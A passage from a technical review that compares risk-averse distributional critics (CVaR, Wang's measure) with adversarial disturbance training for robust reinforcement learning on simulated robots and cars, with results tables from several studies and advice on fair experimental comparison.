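| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.3 ± 5.8 | 635 ± 192 |

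The CVaR constraint did not clearly lower returns, since CPPO's are all within about 1.4 standard errors of PPO's. The study did not include plain TD3, so it is unclear how much M2TD3's pessimism lowered its returns. M2TD3's Hopper score looks like a failure to learn rather than caution, because it settled on a poor policy there and twice as much training did not help.

The study shows its results under changed mass, friction and gravity only in plots. In one plot, after the longer training, M2TD3 matched the study's own new agent on Walker2d under nominal physics and beat it under changed physics. Because the nominal returns were equal, this is a much cleaner comparison of robustness than one between policies that also differ in nominal return.

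That new agent, AD-RRL, borrows from both approaches. It learns a diffusion model that turns random noise into ten-step stretches of robot movement through N small denoising steps. At each step, the program also shifts the stretch by −cΣg, where g is the gradient of the predicted return and Σ the covariance of the noise, with

c = √(2 ln(1/β) / (N gᵀΣg)).

The robot then practises on these unlucky stretches. The formula for c should keep the weight on any stretch within CVaR's limit of 1/β. However, the limit is approximate, because the proof covers only the centre of each shifted step and half the samples land beyond that point.

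Comparing AD-RRL with PolyGRAD isolates the effect of pessimism better than comparing it with the other baselines, because PolyGRAD is essentially the same agent without the shifts. On Hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher than AD-RRL under nominal physics (3,347 against 3,280) but lost more return when the physics changed.

### Risk about the model

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) directly compares a distortion risk measure with adversarial training, but applies the measure to uncertainty about the physics rather than to the outcomes. The agent takes the ordinary mean over chance outcomes within each version of the physics, then gives extra weight to the versions in which that mean is low.

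Suppose the robot on the wet floor assigns equal probability to five possible floors, with fall probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The brisk walk's mean return ranges from 12 on the best floor to 5.6 on the worst. Wang's measure at λ = 0.75 gives 7.3 when applied to these five means, so the robot walks. The same measure gives 2.5 when applied to the outcomes, where the overall chance of a fall is 0.1, so the robot shuffles. If the robot learned that the chance of a fall was exactly 0.1, the value based on the means would rise to 8.8 and the value based on the outcomes would stay at 2.5.

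In a deterministic simulator, the outcomes have no spread, but the agent can still be cautious about different versions of the physics.

The agent needs only recordings from one undisturbed simulator. For each recorded step, the program makes five altered next states,

s̃ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random change of up to 20 per cent in each component of the movement. It computes a training target from each altered state and sorts the five targets. Going from worst to best, Wang's measure gives them weights of 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.

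The adversary in this study takes over the robot's actions in 5 per cent of training steps, rather than pushing the robot, and tries to raise a safety cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, of which at most 100 may be unsafe. All methods used the same underlying algorithm on five simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps each. Queeney and Benosman then changed the length of a pole, the length of a walker's torso or the density of a four-legged robot's torso, and tested every policy without the adversary. Reward and cost in the table are relative to the standard safe agent.

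| Training | Policies within the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe agent | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered next states, Wang's measure | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Altered next states, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Random physics, same property as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Random physics, a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

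Overall, Wang's measure and the adversary did about equally well. The adversary produced safer policies on the two tasks with a four-legged robot, and Wang's measure produced safer ones on the other three. Adversarial training also lowered reward on the two running tasks.

Most of the improvement from 51 to 80 per cent came from varying the next states. The plain, risk-neutral average reached 74 per cent, so the risk measure added 6 of the 29 points. Random physics did well only when the designers had guessed which property would change.

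This is the best controlled evidence available for choosing between the two approaches, but it doesn't show that an ordinary CVaR critic would do as well as training against an adversary. The unaltered recordings contain no variation in physics, so a critic trained on them could not have learned to account for it.

### A cautious driver and a reckless adversary

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) combsines both approaches to train a simulated racing car. The car chose from nine combinations of steering and speed, so this was not continuous control. The protagonist drove for ten steps, then the adversary drove for one. The adversary joined only after 550,000 steps, because the protagonist could not earn any reward when the adversary started earlier.

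Ten value networks, which share their first layers, rated each action. The protagonist chose actions by

mean rating − 0.1 × variance of the ten ratings,

and the adversary added the variance term instead of subtracting it. This term measures ignorance, not chance.

The table shows the average penalty per episode for crashing or getting stuck, at 2.5 points for each step spent crashed or stuck. Values closer to zero are better.

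| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten networks | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten networks, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten networks, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten networks, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten networks, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against the trained adversary, using ten networks instead of one saved 1.5 points. Training with an adversary instead of random actions saved another 1.1. The risk term saved only 0.1 when the training disturbances were random, but 0.9 when they came from an adversary. So the risk term and adversarial training seem to reinforce each other, at least in this game.

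It is less clear that caution itself made the difference. In the last row both agents had the risk term, so the difference may have come more from a bolder adversary than from a more careful driver. The car also chose actions by the mean rating alone at test time, so the risk term could help only by changing what the car experienced in training. The figures are the best averages each method reached, with no measure of variation between runs.

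Pan and colleagues do not say whether each policy faced an adversary trained specifically against it. If all the policies faced the same adversary, a policy could do well simply because that adversary had not learned to exploit its weaknesses.

### A new adversary for each frozen policy

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, used a protocol that avoids this problem. They trained every method with the same underlying algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), froze the finished policies and tested them under three conditions:

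1. no disturbance, which shows how much nominal return the policy gave up;
2. random noise added to the robot's actions;
3. a new adversary, trained from scratch to lower the return of that one frozen policy, with ten random seeds.

In the table, RAP trains against adversaries drawn at random from a group, and ROLAH is Dong and colleagues' new method. Returns are normalised.

| Robot and test | No adversary in training | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
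|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no disturbance | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, no disturbance | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, no disturbance | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
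| Walker2d, noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The HalfCheetah results show why the third condition matters. RARL lost no performance under random noise, so it would have looked robust if that had been the only test. Against a new adversary, it did barely better than a policy trained without an adversary. On Walker2d it did no better than that policy. The Walker2d runs varied a lot, but the pattern fits the concern that a protagonist may learn to beat only the particular adversary it trained against.

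ROLAH trains against a group of m adversaries and maximises the average return against the k most harmful ones. This average is the CVaR at level k/m, taken over adversaries instead of outcomes. Averaging over k adversaries makes the objective less pessimistic than using only the worst one, just as a larger β does.

A comparison with CVaR agents would need more than these three conditions. New adversaries push the same points as the training adversaries did, which favours policies trained against such pushes. Dong and colleagues also changed mass and friction together, which no method had trained on. A fair test would also include a condition in which known dangers become more frequent, since that is the change CVaR guards against. Every policy should face an equally strong and well-trained attacker, including policies trained without one, such as the SAC agent that Wu and colleagues did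 not attack.

### Why results from different papers don't line up

Without a shared experiment, a risk-averse agent's score in one paper and an adversarial agent's score in another may differ only because the agents use different underlying algorithms. The original RARL used TRPO, while QARL and RACER use SAC, and M2TD3 builds on TD3. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, TRPO scored 3,091 on the unchanged Walker2d and PPO scored 1,894. Neither is risk-averse or adversarial, yet the gap between them is more than four times as large as the gap between PPO and its CVaR version.

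SAC complicates the comparison further because its entropy bonus can make a policy more robust without any adversary or risk measure. Enders and colleagues measured this effect in a grid world where an agent collects items, using tests that changed where the items tend to appear. They scored each agent by its gain over a simple greedy rule, as a percentage of the gain SAC achieves when trained on the test conditions. SAC with the bonus switched off late in training reached 20 per cent, their risk-averse agent up to 53 per cent, and SAC with a permanent bonus about 60 per cent. Placing some training items at random locations gave 60 to 80 per cent. Combining risk aversion with the bonus brought no further improvement.

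A risk-averse version of SAC could therefore look more robust than an agent trained without an entropy bonus, even if risk aversion contributes little to the difference. A study can control for this by giving all agents the same bonus, or none.

The effect of the distributional critic needs to be measured separately from that of the risk penalty. Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec did this in 2022 by testing their critic with the risk penalty set to zero. A comparison with adversarial training would need the same critic on both sides, so it would have to include an adversarially trained agent that learns return distributions but maximises the mean. None of the adversarial studies described here includes such an agent. Pan and colleagues' results for one and ten networks show how much changing the critic can affect performance.

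Tuning can also decide which method wins. Wu and colleagues tried several weights for RACER's penalty on disagreement between critics, judging them by final robustness scores. At 10⁻⁴, RACER scored higher than QARL on all four tasks. At 10⁻³ it scored lower on all four, though the differences were within the variation between runs. Queeney and Benosman chose the size of their random changes after trying four values on two of the test tasks, and report no similar search for the adversary's 5 per cent setting. Designers of adversarial methods often set force limits separately for each robot to keep training from collapsing. Users can't tune a method on a change in physics that they don't know in advance.

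A test of CVaR at 0.1 against a force limit of 5 newtons compares two arbitrary settings. It would be more informative to train each kind of agent at several settings, plot the return under changed physics against the nominal return, and compare the two curves where the nominal returns are equal. Using separate sets of changed conditions for tuning and for the final test would prevent either kind of agent from being tuned to the test conditions.

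### The two approaches side by side

Some entries in the table come from a single study. The training times are from *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where training on a laptop took two to three and a half hours for M2TD3 and half an hour for CPPO. Part of that gap comes from the difference between TD3 and PPO, and neither agent is a pure example of the approach it represents.

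| | Risk-averse distributional critic | Learned disturbance adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sets | The risk measure and its level, such as β | The points where the adversary acts and its force limit |
| Changes covered | Outcomes already seen in training that become more frequent, by a factor of up to 1/β for CVaR | Changes that act like forces within the limit, including motions that never occurred in undisturbed training, if the adversary finds them |
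| Training cost | One agent and ordinary data, but many samples to learn rare failures; the related CPPO took about as long as PPO | A second agent, its practice steps and a simulator that can apply the forces; the related M2TD3 took four to seven times as long as CPPO |
| Typical failure | At small β, the agent never learns the task or avoids acting | Training collapses, or the protagonist learns to counter only one kind of disturbance |
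| Evidence of conservatism | Mixed: at most 7 per cent of merges completed at the most cautious setting in simulated traffic, but little lost income at the wind farm and often higher returns on walking robots | Mixed: at most about 1 per cent of the best nominal return lost in the 2017 tests, but less efficient driving in one study and three times DDPG's undisturbed cost for CoDRA on one pendulum task |
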